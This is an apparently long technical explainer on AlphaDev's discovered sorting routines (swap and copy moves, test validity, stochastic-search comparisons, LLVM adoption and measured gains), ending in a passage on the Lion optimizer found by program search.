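Before each move, AlphaDev uses these outputs in a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many possible continuations of the program. The search first follows the instructions that the policy favours, then shifts towards those with high predicted values. AlphaDev chooses its move at random, with probabilities proportional to how often the search tried each instruction. Training then adjusts the policy to match these frequencies, so later searches spend less time on poor instructions. Training took at most two days, with up to 512 copies of AlphaDev playing the game.

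The team also ruled out many moves in advance:

- The program reads memory locations in order.
- It starts using registers in order.
- It can't compare memory locations or conditionally copy a value into one.
- It reads and writes each memory location only once.
- It can't use a register that doesn't yet hold a value.
- It never makes two comparisons in a row.

The third and fifth rules exclude illegal instructions. The others mostly remove different ways of writing the same program, or steps that achieve nothing. For example, two comparisons in a row are pointless because the second overwrites the result of the first. The team can't have applied every rule in every run, because the 17-instruction routine in their supplement reads one number twice and a 20-instruction routine there has two consecutive comparisons.

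### Sorting networks and conditional moves

The routines that AlphaDev had to beat came from sorting networks. Each step in a network, called a comparator, compares the values in two positions and swaps them if the larger one comes first. Three comparators can sort any three numbers. The first acts on the second and third positions, the next on the first and third, and the last on the first and second. If the numbers start as (3, 1, 2), the first comparator changes nothing, the next gives (2, 1, 3), and the last gives (1, 2, 3).

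The obvious way to program a comparator, "if the first is larger, swap them", creates a branch, which can slow a processor down. A conditional move avoids the branch. It copies a value only if the latest comparison had a particular result, but the processor runs the same instructions in the same order either way.

Both ideas were in use well before AlphaDev. In *Applying Sorting Networks to Synthesize Optimized Sorting Libraries* (2015), Codish, Cruz-Filipe and colleagues found that sorting networks offered no real advantage when measured only by the number of comparisons and swaps. The networks were significantly faster in practice because processors can run several instructions at once and perform conditional assignments without branching. *Engineering Faster Sorters for Small Sets of Items* (2019) describes inserting conditional moves by hand where the compiler didn't produce them.

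A comparator that puts the smaller of two values in register x and the larger in register y takes four instructions:

```
mov   x, t     copy x to a spare register t
cmp   x, y     compare y with x
cmovl y, x     if y was less than x, copy y to x
cmovl t, y     if y was less than x, copy the old x to y
```

The first instruction is necessary because the third may overwrite x. Each comparator takes four instructions, so three take 12. Reading three numbers from memory and writing them back takes another six, for a total of 18, the standard length AlphaDev had to beat.

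### The 17-instruction routine

Mankowitz and colleagues print several of AlphaDev's programs in their supplement, including this one for sorting three numbers. The address of the first number, A, is p. The second and third numbers, B and C, are at 4(p) and 8(p). The last column shows the routine running on the input (3, 1, 2).

| | Instruction | Effect | On (3, 1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `mov 4(p), r8d` | reads B into r8d | r8d = 1 |
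| 2 | `mov 8(p), edx` | reads C into edx | edx = 2 |
| 3 | `mov 8(p), ecx` | reads C again, into ecx | ecx = 2 |
| 4 | `cmp r8d, ecx` | compares ecx with r8d | 2 is greater than 1 |
| 5 | `cmovge r8d, edx` | if greater or equal, copies r8d to edx | edx = 1 |
| 6 | `cmovl r8d, ecx` | if less, copies r8d to ecx | no change |
| 7 | `mov ecx, r8d` | copies ecx to r8d | r8d = 2 |
| 8 | `mov (p), eax` | reads A into eax | eax = 3 |
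| 9 | `cmp eax, r8d` | compares r8d with eax | 2 is less than 3 |
| 10 | `cmovge eax, r8d` | if greater or equal, copies eax to r8d | no change |
| 11 | `cmovl eax, ecx` | if less, copies eax to ecx | ecx = 3 |
| 12 | `mov ecx, 8(p)` | writes ecx to the third place | third = 3 |
| 13 | `cmp edx, eax` | compares eax with edx | 3 is greater than 1 |
| 14 | `cmovle edx, r8d` | if less or equal, copies edx to r8d | no change |
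| 15 | `cmovg edx, eax` | if greater, copies edx to eax | eax = 1 |
| 16 | `mov r8d, 4(p)` | writes r8d to the second place | second = 2 |
| 17 | `mov eax, (p)` | writes eax to the first place | first = 1 |

Instructions 4 to 6 are the network's first comparator, which leaves the smaller of B and C in edx and the larger in ecx. Instruction 3 reads C a second time to provide the copy that a comparator needs. Instructions 9 to 11 are the second comparator, and instruction 7 makes its copy. Instructions 13 to 15 replace the third comparator, but they have no copy.

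### The swap move

The standard version has one more instruction, just before instruction 13:

`mov r8d, eax`

At that point, r8d contains the smaller of the two values the second comparator has just ordered. The extra instruction would copy this value to eax for the last comparator. Without that instruction, eax still contains A, so the routine seems to compare the wrong number.

Mankowitz and colleagues explain why this works. Let B and C now stand for the second and third values after the first comparator, so B is at most C. The last two comparators put min(A, B, C) in the first position. Since C is never smaller than B, it can't affect the minimum:

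if B ≤ C, then min(A, B, C) = min(A, B).

The first position therefore needs only a comparison of A with B, and A is already in eax.

The routine also uses that comparison to find the middle number. Before instruction 13, r8d contains min(A, C). If A is at most B, the middle number is B, and instruction 14 copies it to r8d. If A is greater than B, both A and C are at least B, so the middle number is min(A, C), which r8d already contains. The routine is therefore correct for any three numbers, including equal ones.

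The team call this pattern the "swap move". It is simpler to think of it as inserting A into a pair, B and C, that is already in order, so the smallest number must be A or B and the largest must be A or C. This description also helps with sorting more than three numbers, because many sorting networks contain a comparator followed by two others that insert a third value. Mankowitz and colleagues say the same argument saves an instruction in each of these places.

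AlphaDev returned only the instructions. Seven members of the team analysed its programs and came up with the names and formulas. Mankowitz and Michi (2023) write in *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms* that the shortcut "looks like a mistake", and compare it to move 37, a surprising move that DeepMind's AlphaGo made against a leading Go player.

People can easily misread even a very short program if they don't know what it assumes about its input, as an outside programmer found with the version in the paper. In *Understanding DeepMind's Sorting Algorithm*, Justine (2023) turned the paper's short extract into runnable code and tested it on (3, 1, 2), but got (2, 1, 3). Justine realised that the extract covered only the last two comparators and relied on an earlier one to put B and C in order. B and C are already in order in this input, but comparisons in the paper's notation take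 their two operands in the opposite order from real assembly code. The translated version therefore needed B to be at least C, and here B is 1 and C is 2. After adding the first comparator, Justine had a working routine and marked the one `mov` that AlphaDev had made unnecessary.

### The copy move

The second pattern comes from a network for eight numbers, where three comparators in a row act on four values A, B, C and D. They compare the first position with the fourth, then with the third, then with the second. After the first two comparators, the first position contains min(A, C, D). The last comparator therefore puts this value in the second position:

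max(B, min(A, C, D)).

Mankowitz and colleagues state that in this part of the network D is always at least min(A, C), though they don't write out a proof. If so, D can't be smaller than both A and C, and leaving it out doesn't change the minimum:

if D ≥ min(A, C), then min(A, C, D) = min(A, C).

The value in the second position becomes max(B, min(A, C)), which takes one fewer instruction to compute. The other three positions keep their values. The team call this change the "copy move".

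One way to save the instruction is to reuse an old copy of A. The first comparator copies A to a spare register, and the second would normally copy min(A, D), but the inequality makes the old copy sufficient. If C is at most min(A, D), then C is the smallest of the three and can replace the copy. Otherwise the smallest must be A, because the inequality prevents D from being smaller than both A and C.

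The shortcut fails if the inequality doesn't hold. With A = 5, B = 1, C = 4 and D = 3, the three comparators give (1, 3, 4, 5), but the shorter formula gives (1, 4, 4, 5), which omits the 3. The copy move is therefore correct only within a longer program whose earlier steps exclude such values. The swap move also depends on an earlier step, but that step is a single comparator that a reader can easily find.

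### Lengths compared with the standard routines

A standard routine's length is four instructions for each comparator, plus one to read and one to write each number.

| Numbers to sort | Comparators | Standard length | AlphaDev |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 18 | 17 |
| 4 | 5 | 28 | 28 |
| 5 | 9 | 46 | 42 |

AlphaDev found no shorter routine for sorting four numbers, and there probably isn't one. Leaving out the instructions that read and write memory, Ullrich and Hack searched for a routine of 19 instructions and ruled out every possibility after two weeks. The standard sorting network uses 20, so it is as short as possible in this setting.

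Mankowitz and colleagues report that a search of about 10³² programs for sorting three numbers found none shorter than 17 instructions. Ullrich and Hack confirmed this minimum for programs made of moves, comparisons and conditional moves. *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (Neri, 2023) gives shorter routines that use a loop or other instructions, so the minimum doesn't apply to all assembly code.

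The swap move seems to account for three of the four instructions saved in the routine for sorting five numbers. The team later based a C++ version on a slightly longer routine, with 43 instructions, and Justine's translation of it uses the move three times. Mankowitz and colleagues don't identify a pattern that explains the fourth saved instruction.

For longer lists, the team changed the network and the learning method, and guided the search with correct programs that weren't the shortest. This version of AlphaDev saved three instructions for six numbers, two for seven and one for eight. The copy move alone would explain the saving for eight.

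### Comparison with stochastic search

To find out whether reinforcement learning was necessary, Mankowitz and colleagues built a second version, AlphaDev-S, that changes programs at random. It can add an instruction, swap two, or replace all or part of one. It usually keeps a change if it lowers a score based on the number of sorting errors and the program's length, and otherwise rejects it. They gave this version at least as much time and computing power as AlphaDev.

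When AlphaDev-S started from an empty program, it never found a working routine. When it started from a standard sorting network, it matched AlphaDev's lengths for three, four and five numbers. Ullrich and Hack put the search times next to those of their own method, a systematic search that discards equivalent and unpromising programs:

| Search | Starting point | Three numbers | Four numbers | Five numbers |
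|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaDev | empty program | 6 minutes | 30 minutes | about 17.5 hours |
| AlphaDev-S | sorting network | 0.4 seconds | 0.6 seconds | about 6 hours |
| Ullrich and Hack | empty program | 0.1 seconds | 2.4 seconds | 11 minutes |

The first two searches ran on Google's specialised processors and the third on an ordinary notebook computer. Finding these particular routines therefore clearly didn't require reinforcement learning. AlphaDev still needed to try far fewer programs. Across all the sorting tasks, including some with branches, it explored at most 12 million, while AlphaDev-S explored up to 31 trillion.

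Stochastic search also depends on how well people adapt it to the problem. The team tuned AlphaDev-S for sorting. Ullrich and Hack tried Stoke, a similar existing tool, but it failed to find a shortest routine for three numbers even when they started it from a sorting network.

An even simpler search could have found the swap move by deleting each instruction in turn from the 18-instruction version of the routine above and rerunning the tests. Deleting `mov r8d, eax` leaves a correct program, but only because eax still contains A at that point. In the version of the network that Ullrich and Hack print, the last comparator makes its copy in a different register, and deleting that copy breaks the routine. People who tried this search on that version could easily have concluded that every instruction was necessary.

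### Why people could find the patterns

Without branches, each instruction runs exactly once and in the same order. The sorting routines also contain no unexplained constants like those in FunSearch's priority functions. A reader can therefore go through the program once and write the contents of each register as a minimum or maximum of the inputs. After instruction 11, for example, ecx contains max(A, B, C) for any inputs. In a program with branches, the reader would need a separate formula for each path.

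The programs are also short enough that unnecessary instructions are easy to recognise, because nothing uses their results. The supplement includes routines for three numbers with 18, 19 and 20 instructions, which AlphaDev found on the way to the shortest ones. In the 18-instruction routine, the second-last instruction copies a value to ecx, which the program never uses again. The 19-instruction routine reads the third number into eax and immediately overwrites it with the second. Without such steps, all three routines would have 17 instructions. AlphaDev's length penalty favours programs without them.

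The standard sorting network was probably the most important help in understanding AlphaDev's routine for three numbers. AlphaDev didn't start from a network, but the routine still begins with two ordinary comparators. A reader who knows the network can match the instructions to it and find that only one, a copy, is missing. Explaining why that copy isn't needed is much easier than explaining why the whole program works. Ullrich and Hack similarly describe one of their own shortest routines as two standard comparators followed by a block that isn't a standard comparator.

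It probably didn't matter much which of the shortest routines AlphaDev found. Ullrich and Hack listed all 5,602 of the shortest routines for sorting three numbers and found that these use only 23 different combinations of instructions. Many are the same program with registers renamed or instructions in a different order.

### A program that passes every 0-1 test

Testing can prove that these routines are correct because they only copy and compare numbers, so they treat (3, 1, 2) exactly like (50, 7, 20). Three numbers have 13 possible orderings, six without ties and seven with them. A routine that sorts one example of each will sort any three numbers. AlphaDev's evaluator used all 13 orderings for three numbers, all 75 for four and all 541 for five.

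The tests with ties are necessary. Ullrich and Hack use only the orderings without ties, six for three numbers, and argue that these are enough, but some programs built from their instructions pass those tests and still fail on ties. For example, suppose a routine for sorting two numbers, x and y, has a spare register that starts at 0. It copies x to the spare register if x is smaller than y, or y if x is larger, so a tie leaves the register at 0. It then copies x to y if x was larger, and finally copies the spare register to x. This sorts any two different numbers but turns (1, 1) into (0, 1).

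The number of orderings grows quickly, to 4,683 for six numbers and 545,835 for eight. Ordinary sorting networks, which are made only of comparators, need far fewer tests. By the zero-one principle, such a network sorts every input if it sorts every input consisting of 0s and 1s. For eight numbers, this takes 256 tests.

The principle also applies to the inequality behind the copy move, because the steps before that move in the standard network are all comparators. If D were ever smaller than both A and C, some input of 0s and 1s would give D = 0 and A = C = 1 at the same point. Running those steps on the 256 inputs would therefore show whether the inequality always holds.

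The principle doesn't hold for all assembly programs, however. Mankowitz and colleagues give a 26-instruction program that sorts all 16 inputs of four 0s and 1s but fails on (4, 3, 2, 1). On the right are the values it produces for that input:

```
 1  mov    (p), eax      eax = 4
 2  mov    4(p), ecx     ecx = 3
 3  mov    8(p), edx     edx = 2
 4  mov    12(p), edi    edi = 1
 5  mov    ecx, r8d      r8d = 3
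 6  mov    edx, ebx      ebx = 2
 7  cmp    edi, r8d      3 is greater than 1
 8  cmovle edi, ecx      no change
 9  cmovge edi, r8d      r8d = 1
10  cmp    eax, r8d      1 is less than 4
11  cmovle eax, edi      edi = 4
12  cmovge eax, r8d      no change
13  cmp    ecx, ebx      2 is less than 3
14  cmovge r8d, ebx      no change
15  cmovle ecx, edx      edx = 3
16  cmovge ecx, r8d      no change
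17  mov    ebx, (p)      first = 2
18  cmp    edi, r8d      1 is less than 4
19  cmovge edi, ebx      no change
20  mov    ebx, 4(p)     second = 2
21  cmp    edx, edi      4 is greater than 3
22  cmovge edx, r8d      r8d = 3
23  mov    r8d, 8(p)     third = 3
24  cmp    eax, edx      3 is less than 4
25  cmovle eax, edx      edx = 4
26  mov    edx, 12(p)    fourth = 4
```

The result is (2, 2, 3, 4). The program has lost the 1 and written the 2 twice.

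The error is in instruction 14, which should put the smallest number in ebx. Tests on inputs of 0s and 1s never reveal it because those inputs have so many ties. For example, replacing every number in (4, 3, 2, 1) that is at least 2 with a 1, and the other with a 0, gives (1, 1, 1, 0). Instruction 13 then compares 1 with 1, and because they are equal, instruction 14 correctly copies the 0 from r8d to ebx. With the original numbers, instruction 13 compares 2 with 3, which are not equal, so the smallest number stays in r8d until instruction 22 overwrites it.

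This program is two instructions shorter than AlphaDev's correct routine for four numbers, so a search that tested programs only on 0s and 1s could have reported it as a new record.

The team wanted to use the shorter tests for six or more numbers, so they looked for a condition that would make them reliable. They proved that the zero-one principle still holds if every conditional move involves only values between the two that the program last compared, inclusive. With 0s and 1s, this only needs checking when the two compared values are equal. The value that a conditional move would copy and the value it would replace must then both equal them too. Instruction 14 breaks this rule on (1, 1, 1, 0), where the compared values are both 1 but r8d contains 0. The 17-instruction routine always satisfies the rule, so the eight inputs of three 0s and 1s would have been enough to test it.

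## AlphaDev's branching routines, the C++ rewrite and later improvements

AlphaDev also wrote routines for lists of up to three, four or five numbers. These routines need branches because they have to check how long the list is. With branches, the length of a program is a poor guide to its speed. In samples of correct programs, Mankowitz and colleagues found a correlation between length and latency of 0.65 for lists of up to three numbers, about zero for up to four, and −0.68 for up to five, where longer programs tended to be faster.

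The team therefore ran separate searches that rewarded low latency directly. They timed programs on 100 machines and used the fifth percentile of the measurements. Timing every candidate would have taken too long, so part of the neural network learned to predict latency, and the evaluator timed fewer than 0.002% of the programs.

### Sorting up to four numbers

The human-written benchmark for sorting up to four numbers checks the list's length and then runs a separate sorting network for two, three or four numbers. By the usual count, these networks need 8, 18 and 28 instructions, for a total of 54 of the benchmark's 66. The other 12 presumably check the length and jump to the right network.

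AlphaDev's routine has 37 instructions, because lists of three and four numbers share code. If the list has two numbers, the routine sorts them and stops. Otherwise it sorts the first three. If there is a fourth, the routine then inserts it among the three that are already in order. Calling those three A, B and C, from smallest to largest, and the new number D, the result is

min(A, D), max(A, min(B, D)), max(B, min(C, D)), max(C, D).

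For the list (5, 2, 7, 4), the first stage gives 2, 5 and 7, and inserting the 4 gives (2, 4, 5, 7). The insertion needs only three comparators, while a network for four unsorted numbers needs five. But the first stage also uses three, so a list of four would pass through six in all, which means that sharing code shortens the program without necessarily reducing the work.

| Longest list | Instructions, AlphaDev | Instructions, benchmark | Reduction in latency |
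|---|---|---|---|
| 3 numbers | 21 | 33 | 3.9% |
| 4 numbers | 37 | 66 | 5.3% |
| 5 numbers | 63 | 115 | 5.8% |

The lengths and the latencies come from different searches, so the 37-instruction routine may not be the one that was 5.3% faster.

The sorting method in AlphaDev's routine is ordinary, although Mankowitz and colleagues call the approach completely different from the benchmark's. LLVM, an open-source collection of compilers and libraries, has a branching routine for exactly four values that also sorts the first three and then moves the fourth down into place. AlphaDev's routine uses this method to avoid writing a full network for each length.

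### A decoder that tests and clears a bit at once

The team also applied AlphaDev to a routine from Protocol Buffers, a Google format for storing and sending data. The format saves space by using fewer bytes for smaller whole numbers. Each byte holds seven bits of the number, starting with the lowest seven, and its top bit is 1 if another byte follows. The number 300 takes two bytes, 10101100 and 00000010. Without their top bits, these are 44 and 2, and 44 + 2 × 128 = 300.

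A decoder has to test each marker and then clear it, so that it doesn't count as part of the number. This usually takes two instructions, but AlphaDev found a way to do both with one addition. After reading the first byte, the routine adds −128. The first byte of 300 is 172 with its marker, so the addition clears the marker and leaves 44.

The same addition sets a flag that shows whether the marker was 1. The carry flag would work, for example. A 32-bit register represents −128 as 2³² − 128, so adding it to 172 gives a result too large for the register, which sets the carry to 1. A byte whose marker is 0 is at most 127, so the result fits and the carry is 0.

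For later bytes, the routine adds −2⁷ᴮ, where B is the number of bytes it has read. Each new byte's bits go seven places further left, so the second marker is worth 2¹⁴, or 16,384. After the routine reads the second byte of 300, the register contains 300. Adding −16,384 produces no carry, which means the number is complete. The addition changes the register, so the routine must either keep a copy of 300 elsewhere or restore it. Mankowitz and colleagues don't say which, only that later instructions use the flag.

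A reader can easily verify the trick. The marker is the highest bit in the register that can be 1, and all the bits below it add up to less than its value. Subtracting that value therefore leaves a number of at least zero only if the marker was 1. Being able to check this by reading is useful because the evaluator tested the decoder on just 80 inputs, chosen to cover common uses. Unlike the tests for the sorting routines, these can't prove that the whole decoder is correct.

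AlphaDev's decoder has 27 instructions, compared with 31 in the open-source version, and decodes single values in about a third of the time. It also has no branches, unlike the open-source version. The team didn't measure how much of the gain came from the new trick.

### A longer program that runs faster

The faster program for Buttons, a programming-contest problem, was the longer one. The problem has two buttons, of sizes A and B. Pressing a button earns as many coins as its size and then reduces its size by one. The task is to find the most coins that two presses can earn, which is the largest of 2A − 1, 2B − 1 and A + B.

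A correct human solution had 13 instructions. AlphaDev's had 29 but took about 12% less time, because it replaced slow multiplications with additions and subtractions. For example, a program can compute 2A − 1 as A + A − 1. A penalty on length would have discouraged this solution. Rewarding speed can therefore produce longer programs, which leave people with more to read.

### Rewriting the sorting routines in C++

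The team worked out what the assembly code for the fixed-length sorting routines did and rewrote it in C++ to make the routines easier for people to use. In January 2022, more than a year before the paper appeared, Marco Gelmi (2022) submitted the C++ version to LLVM's standard library as *Introduce branchless sorting functions for sort3, sort4 and sort5*.

The team turned the swap move, the shortcut that saves a copy, into a small function. With shorter names and ordinary integers, it looks like this:

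```c
// puts a, b and c in order, provided that b <= c already
void insert(int *a, int *b, int *c) {
    int less = *c < *a;
    int low = less ? *c : *a;
    *c = less ? *a : *c;
    less = low < *b;
    *a = less ? *a : *b;
    *b = less ? *b : low;
}
```

An expression such as `less ? *c : *a` means "`*c` if `less` is true, otherwise `*a`". Compilers can often turn it into a conditional move instead of a branch. The second-last assignment contains the swap move. An ordinary comparator would use `low`, the smaller of the original a and c, where this function uses `*a`. The two are interchangeable because if `low` is smaller than b, it can't be c and must be a.

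A comment in the library's function states the same condition, that the last two values are already in order. The assembly depends on this condition but has no place to express it. Justine misread the paper's extract at first, but understood it after reading the C++ version.

The new routine for three numbers consists of one comparator and one call to this function. The routine for five uses three comparators and three calls. The routine for four is an ordinary network of five comparators and doesn't use the swap move.

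AlphaDev's shortest routine for sorting five numbers has 42 instructions, but the team translated one with 43 because it gave more efficient C++ code. They don't explain why, though the listings suggest a reason. The 43-instruction routine divides into three comparators of four instructions each, three insertions of seven each, and ten instructions that read and write memory. In the 42-instruction routine, one conditional move both completes a comparison and makes the copy that the next comparison needs. This saves an instruction but makes the routine harder to divide into separate functions. A compiler might not preserve the saving anyway, since it chooses its own instructions.

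Mankowitz and Michi acknowledge that searching for assembly code has limits as programs grow. They say the team was exploring whether AlphaDev could optimise C++ code directly, which would be more useful to developers.

### The public review

LLVM's reviewers mainly wanted to know when the new code would be faster. Klauser (2022) asked why it was limited to integers and noticed poor results for lists of four. In a reply that Klauser later quoted, the team said the tests behind these results had repeatedly sorted the same ordering. A processor predicts which way each branch will go, and repetition makes this easy, so the old branching code did unusually well. On random lists of four, the new code was much faster. Klauser accepted this explanation and approved the code after checking the sorting logic.

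O'Dwyer (2022) assumed that the speed of sorting four or fewer values didn't matter much, and thought it would be worth sorting them a little slower to sort large lists faster. In a later comment, O'Dwyer asked the team not to copy the comparison function unnecessarily and to add a test for this.

The team extended the code to floating-point numbers, which computers use for fractions. Klauser then suggested other small data types, such as one that holds either an integer or nothing. Gelmi found that the new code was no faster for that type on an Intel processor. On an ARM processor, it was about 2% slower when sorting three values and 14% slower when sorting four and five. Gelmi thought the compiler wasn't producing conditional moves for this type.

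Dionne (2022) asked whether conditional moves were "basically where the improvements come from". In April, after the team restricted the new code to a few comparisons known to benefit from it, Dionne called accepting it a "no-brainer". The code became part of the library two days later.

The library's code from June 2025 still uses the branchless routines for built-in number types with simple comparisons, and the older branching ones for other cases. According to LLVM's change log, in August 2024 Klauser simplified how the library chooses between them. The developers withdrew this change in September because of a problem with small inputs and restored it in October.

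### The measured gains

Mankowitz and colleagues compared the old and new libraries on three processors. A negative number in the table means that the new version took less time:

| Processor | Type of number | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers | 262,144 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Skylake | 32-bit integer | −55% | −64% | −71% | −1.0% |
| Intel Skylake | 64-bit integer | −56% | −64% | −71% | −1.3% |
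| Intel Skylake | floating-point | −61% | −69% | −71% | +1.2% |
| ARMv8 | 32-bit integer | −51% | −58% | −61% | −1.7% |
| ARMv8 | 64-bit integer | −49% | −57% | −59% | −0.5% |
| ARMv8 | floating-point | −55% | −61% | −59% | −1.6% |
| AMD Zen 2 | 32-bit integer | −60% | −70% | −70% | no clear change |
| AMD Zen 2 | 64-bit integer | −60% | −70% | −74% | −2.8% |
| AMD Zen 2 | floating-point | −67% | −75% | −79% | −0.8% |

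The paper summarises these results as improvements of up to 70% for five numbers and about 1.7% for more than 250,000. The gain on long lists is much smaller because most of the time goes into splitting the list, which the new code doesn't change. On the Intel processor, the new version was slightly slower for most longer lists of floating-point numbers, by 2.1% for 16 numbers and by 0.4% to 1.2% for 256 or more.

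### Where the gains came from

Mankowitz and colleagues credit both the branchless code and the swap move, without saying how much each contributed. Nearly all of the gain probably came from removing branches. The new routine for four numbers doesn't use the swap move, but in their measurements it still took 57% to 75% less time than the old one, a reduction similar to those for three and five numbers.

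The results on ARM support this. An ARM processor has an instruction that chooses between two registers and writes the result to a third, so a comparator doesn't need to make a copy first. Justine wrote an ARM routine that sorts three values without any such copies. The swap move therefore saves nothing there, but the new routines still took at most about half as long as the old ones. The slower results for Gelmi's integer-or-nothing type also fit, since the compiler apparently didn't produce conditional moves for it.

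The swap move may save little time even on the processors it was designed for. Ullrich and Hack explain that a modern processor can copy a register without doing any calculation, by changing its record of which register holds which value. Removing the copy instruction still saves space and decoding work, but it saves less time than removing a comparison would.

### Shorter and faster routines from other people

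Neri tested the swap move by timing AlphaDev's 17-instruction routine against straightforward C++ code for the standard network. Two compilers turned that code into 18 instructions, including the copy that AlphaDev had removed. AlphaDev's routine took 1.06 to 1.29 times as long as the compiled C++ code, depending on the processor and compiler.

Neri also wrote the two shorter routines that show 17 instructions is not a general minimum. One has 14 instructions and uses a loop to save space. It puts the first two numbers in order and compares the larger with the third. If the third is smaller, the routine swaps them and returns to the start.

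The other routine has 15 instructions and no branches. It compares all three pairs, combines the results into one number, and uses that number to look up in a table where each value should go. For (3, 1, 2), the table sends the 3 to the third place, the 1 to the first and the 2 to the second. The routine starts building the lookup number by subtracting a register and the carry from that same register, the same idiom that Massalin's superoptimizer had found in 1987.

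Ullrich and Hack timed all 5,602 of the shortest routines made only of moves, comparisons and conditional moves, along with AlphaDev's, Neri's and some of their own handwritten code. They ran each one by itself and as part of two standard methods for sorting long lists, quicksort and mergesort. For Neri's and the handwritten code, they used whichever version did best in each test. The times are in milliseconds:

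| Routine for three numbers | Alone | In quicksort | In mergesort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ullrich and Hack's best | 5.8 | 759 | 1,223 |
| AlphaDev | 6.7 | 787 | 1,297 |
| Neri | 7.1 | 776 | 1,220 |
| Handwritten, using the standard swap function | 6.6 | 778 | 1,318 |
| Handwritten, swapping values in memory | 27.7 | 829 | 1,362 |

AlphaDev's routine ranked 1,494th when run alone. The handwritten code in the fourth row, which the compiler turned into 18 branchless instructions, was slightly faster. Neri's 18-instruction version was slightly slower than AlphaDev's here, so it isn't faster in every test. Neri's 15-instruction routine did better within the longer sorts and came first in mergesort. The slowest of the shortest routines took 10.9 milliseconds, nearly twice as long as the fastest, so counting instructions can help a search find good routines but can't identify the fastest one.

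Ullrich and Hack timed a sample of 4,000 routines for sorting four numbers. The best took 9.4 milliseconds when run alone, compared with 10.4 for AlphaDev's. For five numbers, the times were 14.8 and 16.2. *Faster Sorting Beyond DeepMind's AlphaDev*, from the company Mimicry, describes a routine that works out where every number should go and then rearranges them all at once, using instructions that handle several values together. When Ullrich and Hack ran the routines alone, Mimicry's was slower than AlphaDev's for three numbers but faster than all the others for four. Within quicksort, it was slightly faster than AlphaDev's for three numbers and slightly slower for four.

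Small sorting routines don't help every program. Justine translated the new C++ code into C, used it in a quicksort, and measured 255 megabytes per second. The same program reached 275 megabytes per second when it used a simple insertion sort on short lists instead of the special routines for two to five numbers.

Ullrich and Hack also searched for programs that use instructions for computing a minimum or maximum directly. With these instructions, the standard network for three numbers needs nine instructions, not counting memory access, but they found a routine with eight. The formulas they give for it are the same as those for the swap move. It took 14% less time than the nine-instruction network and 21% less than their best routine with conditional moves. An analysis showed that the processor could run more of the routine's instructions at the same time. One reason, visible in the swap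 move's formula, is that the processor can compute min(A, B) without waiting for the comparison of A with C.

### Whether the saving was new

On the programmers' discussion site Hacker News, a commenter with experience of sorting code rejected the claim that AlphaDev had found new sorting algorithms. The commenter described the shorter routine for three numbers as an insertion sort written out step by step, and said the 70% gain arose because the library had previously had no branchless sorting network.

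The second point is right, since Codish and colleagues showed in 2015 that such networks could speed up the short sorts within quicksort. The first point is partly right. Inserting a number into a sorted pair is an old idea, and it explains why the swap move works. But the commenter doesn't cite an earlier routine that left out the copy, and Justine wasn't surprised that computer scientists could have missed this for decades, because the copy appears to do something useful. So AlphaDev probably found a new way to save one instruction in a familiar method, which is a much smaller discovery than a new sorting algorithm.

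The commenter also disputed the claim that this was the first change in over a decade, pointing out that LLVM had fixed a serious speed problem in its sorting function in late 2021. The paper makes the claim only about the routines for three, four and five values, so the earlier fix may not contradict it. Another commenter replied that the important result was that a program had found the improvement automatically. The first commenter agreed that the research was good and said they were criticizing how DeepMind had presented it.

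Someone else in the discussion, who said they had reviewed AlphaDev's work, called the results "incomprehensible for humans". The swap move seems to contradict this, since it can be explained in one line. The description may fit AlphaDev's hash function better. A hash function turns data into a number that programs use to look the data up quickly. For inputs of 9 to 16 bytes, AlphaDev replaced two multiplications with one multiplication and a rotation of the bits. Mankowitz and Michi report that this was 30% faster, and Google released it in Abseil, its open-source C++ library.

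A good hash function rarely gives different inputs the same number, but nobody can test every input. The reviewer said the function had almost passed a standard set of tests and worked well on real data. Another commenter worried that rotating by a fixed amount might suit the test data too closely. Readers can tell from the code what the rotation does, but not how often the inputs people use will collide.

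## The Lion optimizer, simplified by people from a longer evolved program

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, until it makes good predictions. At each step, the network processes a batch of examples, and a loss function measures its errors as a single number. The computer then calculates each weight's gradient, which is how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased. An optimizer is the rule that turns these gradients into changes to the weights. The simplest rule moves each weight against its gradient, in proportion to the gradient's size and to a setting called the learning rate. AdamW, the usual choice for large networks, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradients and one of their squares, and divides the first by the square root of the second to get the change. It also shrinks every weight slightly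 at each step, which is called weight decay.

In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) used program search to look for a better optimizer. The search returned a program of 21 statements, which they reduced to six and named Lion.

### The search

Each candidate program was a list of assignments, and each assignment called one of more than 40 mathematical functions. The program received the weights `w`, their gradients `g`, the learning rate `lr` and two variables, `m` and `v`, that carried information from one training step to the next. AdamW keeps its two averages in these variables, but a candidate could use them for anything.

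The search started from a population of 1,000 copies of AdamW. In each round it picked two programs at random, copied the better one and inserted, deleted or altered one statement in the copy. The new program then replaced the oldest one. This method is a form of genetic programming and did not use an LLM. Starting from AdamW helped a great deal. When Chen and colleagues generated two million programs at random, the best was much worse than AdamW.

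To score a program, the evaluator used it to train a small network for up to 20 minutes, then measured how well the network classified images or predicted text. About 90% of new programs computed the same thing as an earlier one, so the evaluator could reuse the old score. The search still took about 3,000 processor-days.

In many runs, scores on the small tasks kept rising after performance on larger tasks had begun to fall. The team therefore retested promising programs on a task about ten times the size of the small ones. Only programs that beat the baseline there went on to a task about 100 times the size of the small ones.

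### From 21 statements to six

The search was designed to keep statements that had no effect, because each mutation changed only one statement and such a statement could be a step towards a larger change. By the end of a typical run, about 70% of a program's statements had no effect. In the program that became Lion, the share was smaller, at eight statements out of 21.

The table shows each statement of this program, with rounded constants, beside the part of Lion it became. The function `interp(x, y, a)` means (1 − a)x + ay.

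| | Evolved program | Lion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `g = clip(g, lr)` | removed after tests |
| 2 | `m = clip(m, lr)` | no effect |
| 3 | `v845 = sqrt(0.627)` | no effect |
| 4 | `v968 = sign(v)` | no effect |
| 5 | `v968 = v - v` | no effect |
| 6 | `g = arcsin(g)` | removed after tests |
| 7 | `m = interp(g, v, 0.9)` | `update = interp(gradient, momentum, 0.9)` |
| 8 | `v1 = m * m` | part of `update = sign(update)` |
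| 9 | `v = interp(g, m, 1.109)` | `momentum = interp(gradient, momentum, 0.99)` |
| 10 | `v845 = tanh(v845)` | no effect |
| 11 | `lr = lr * 0.000217` | the user sets the learning rate |
| 12 | `update = m * lr` | `update = update * lr` |
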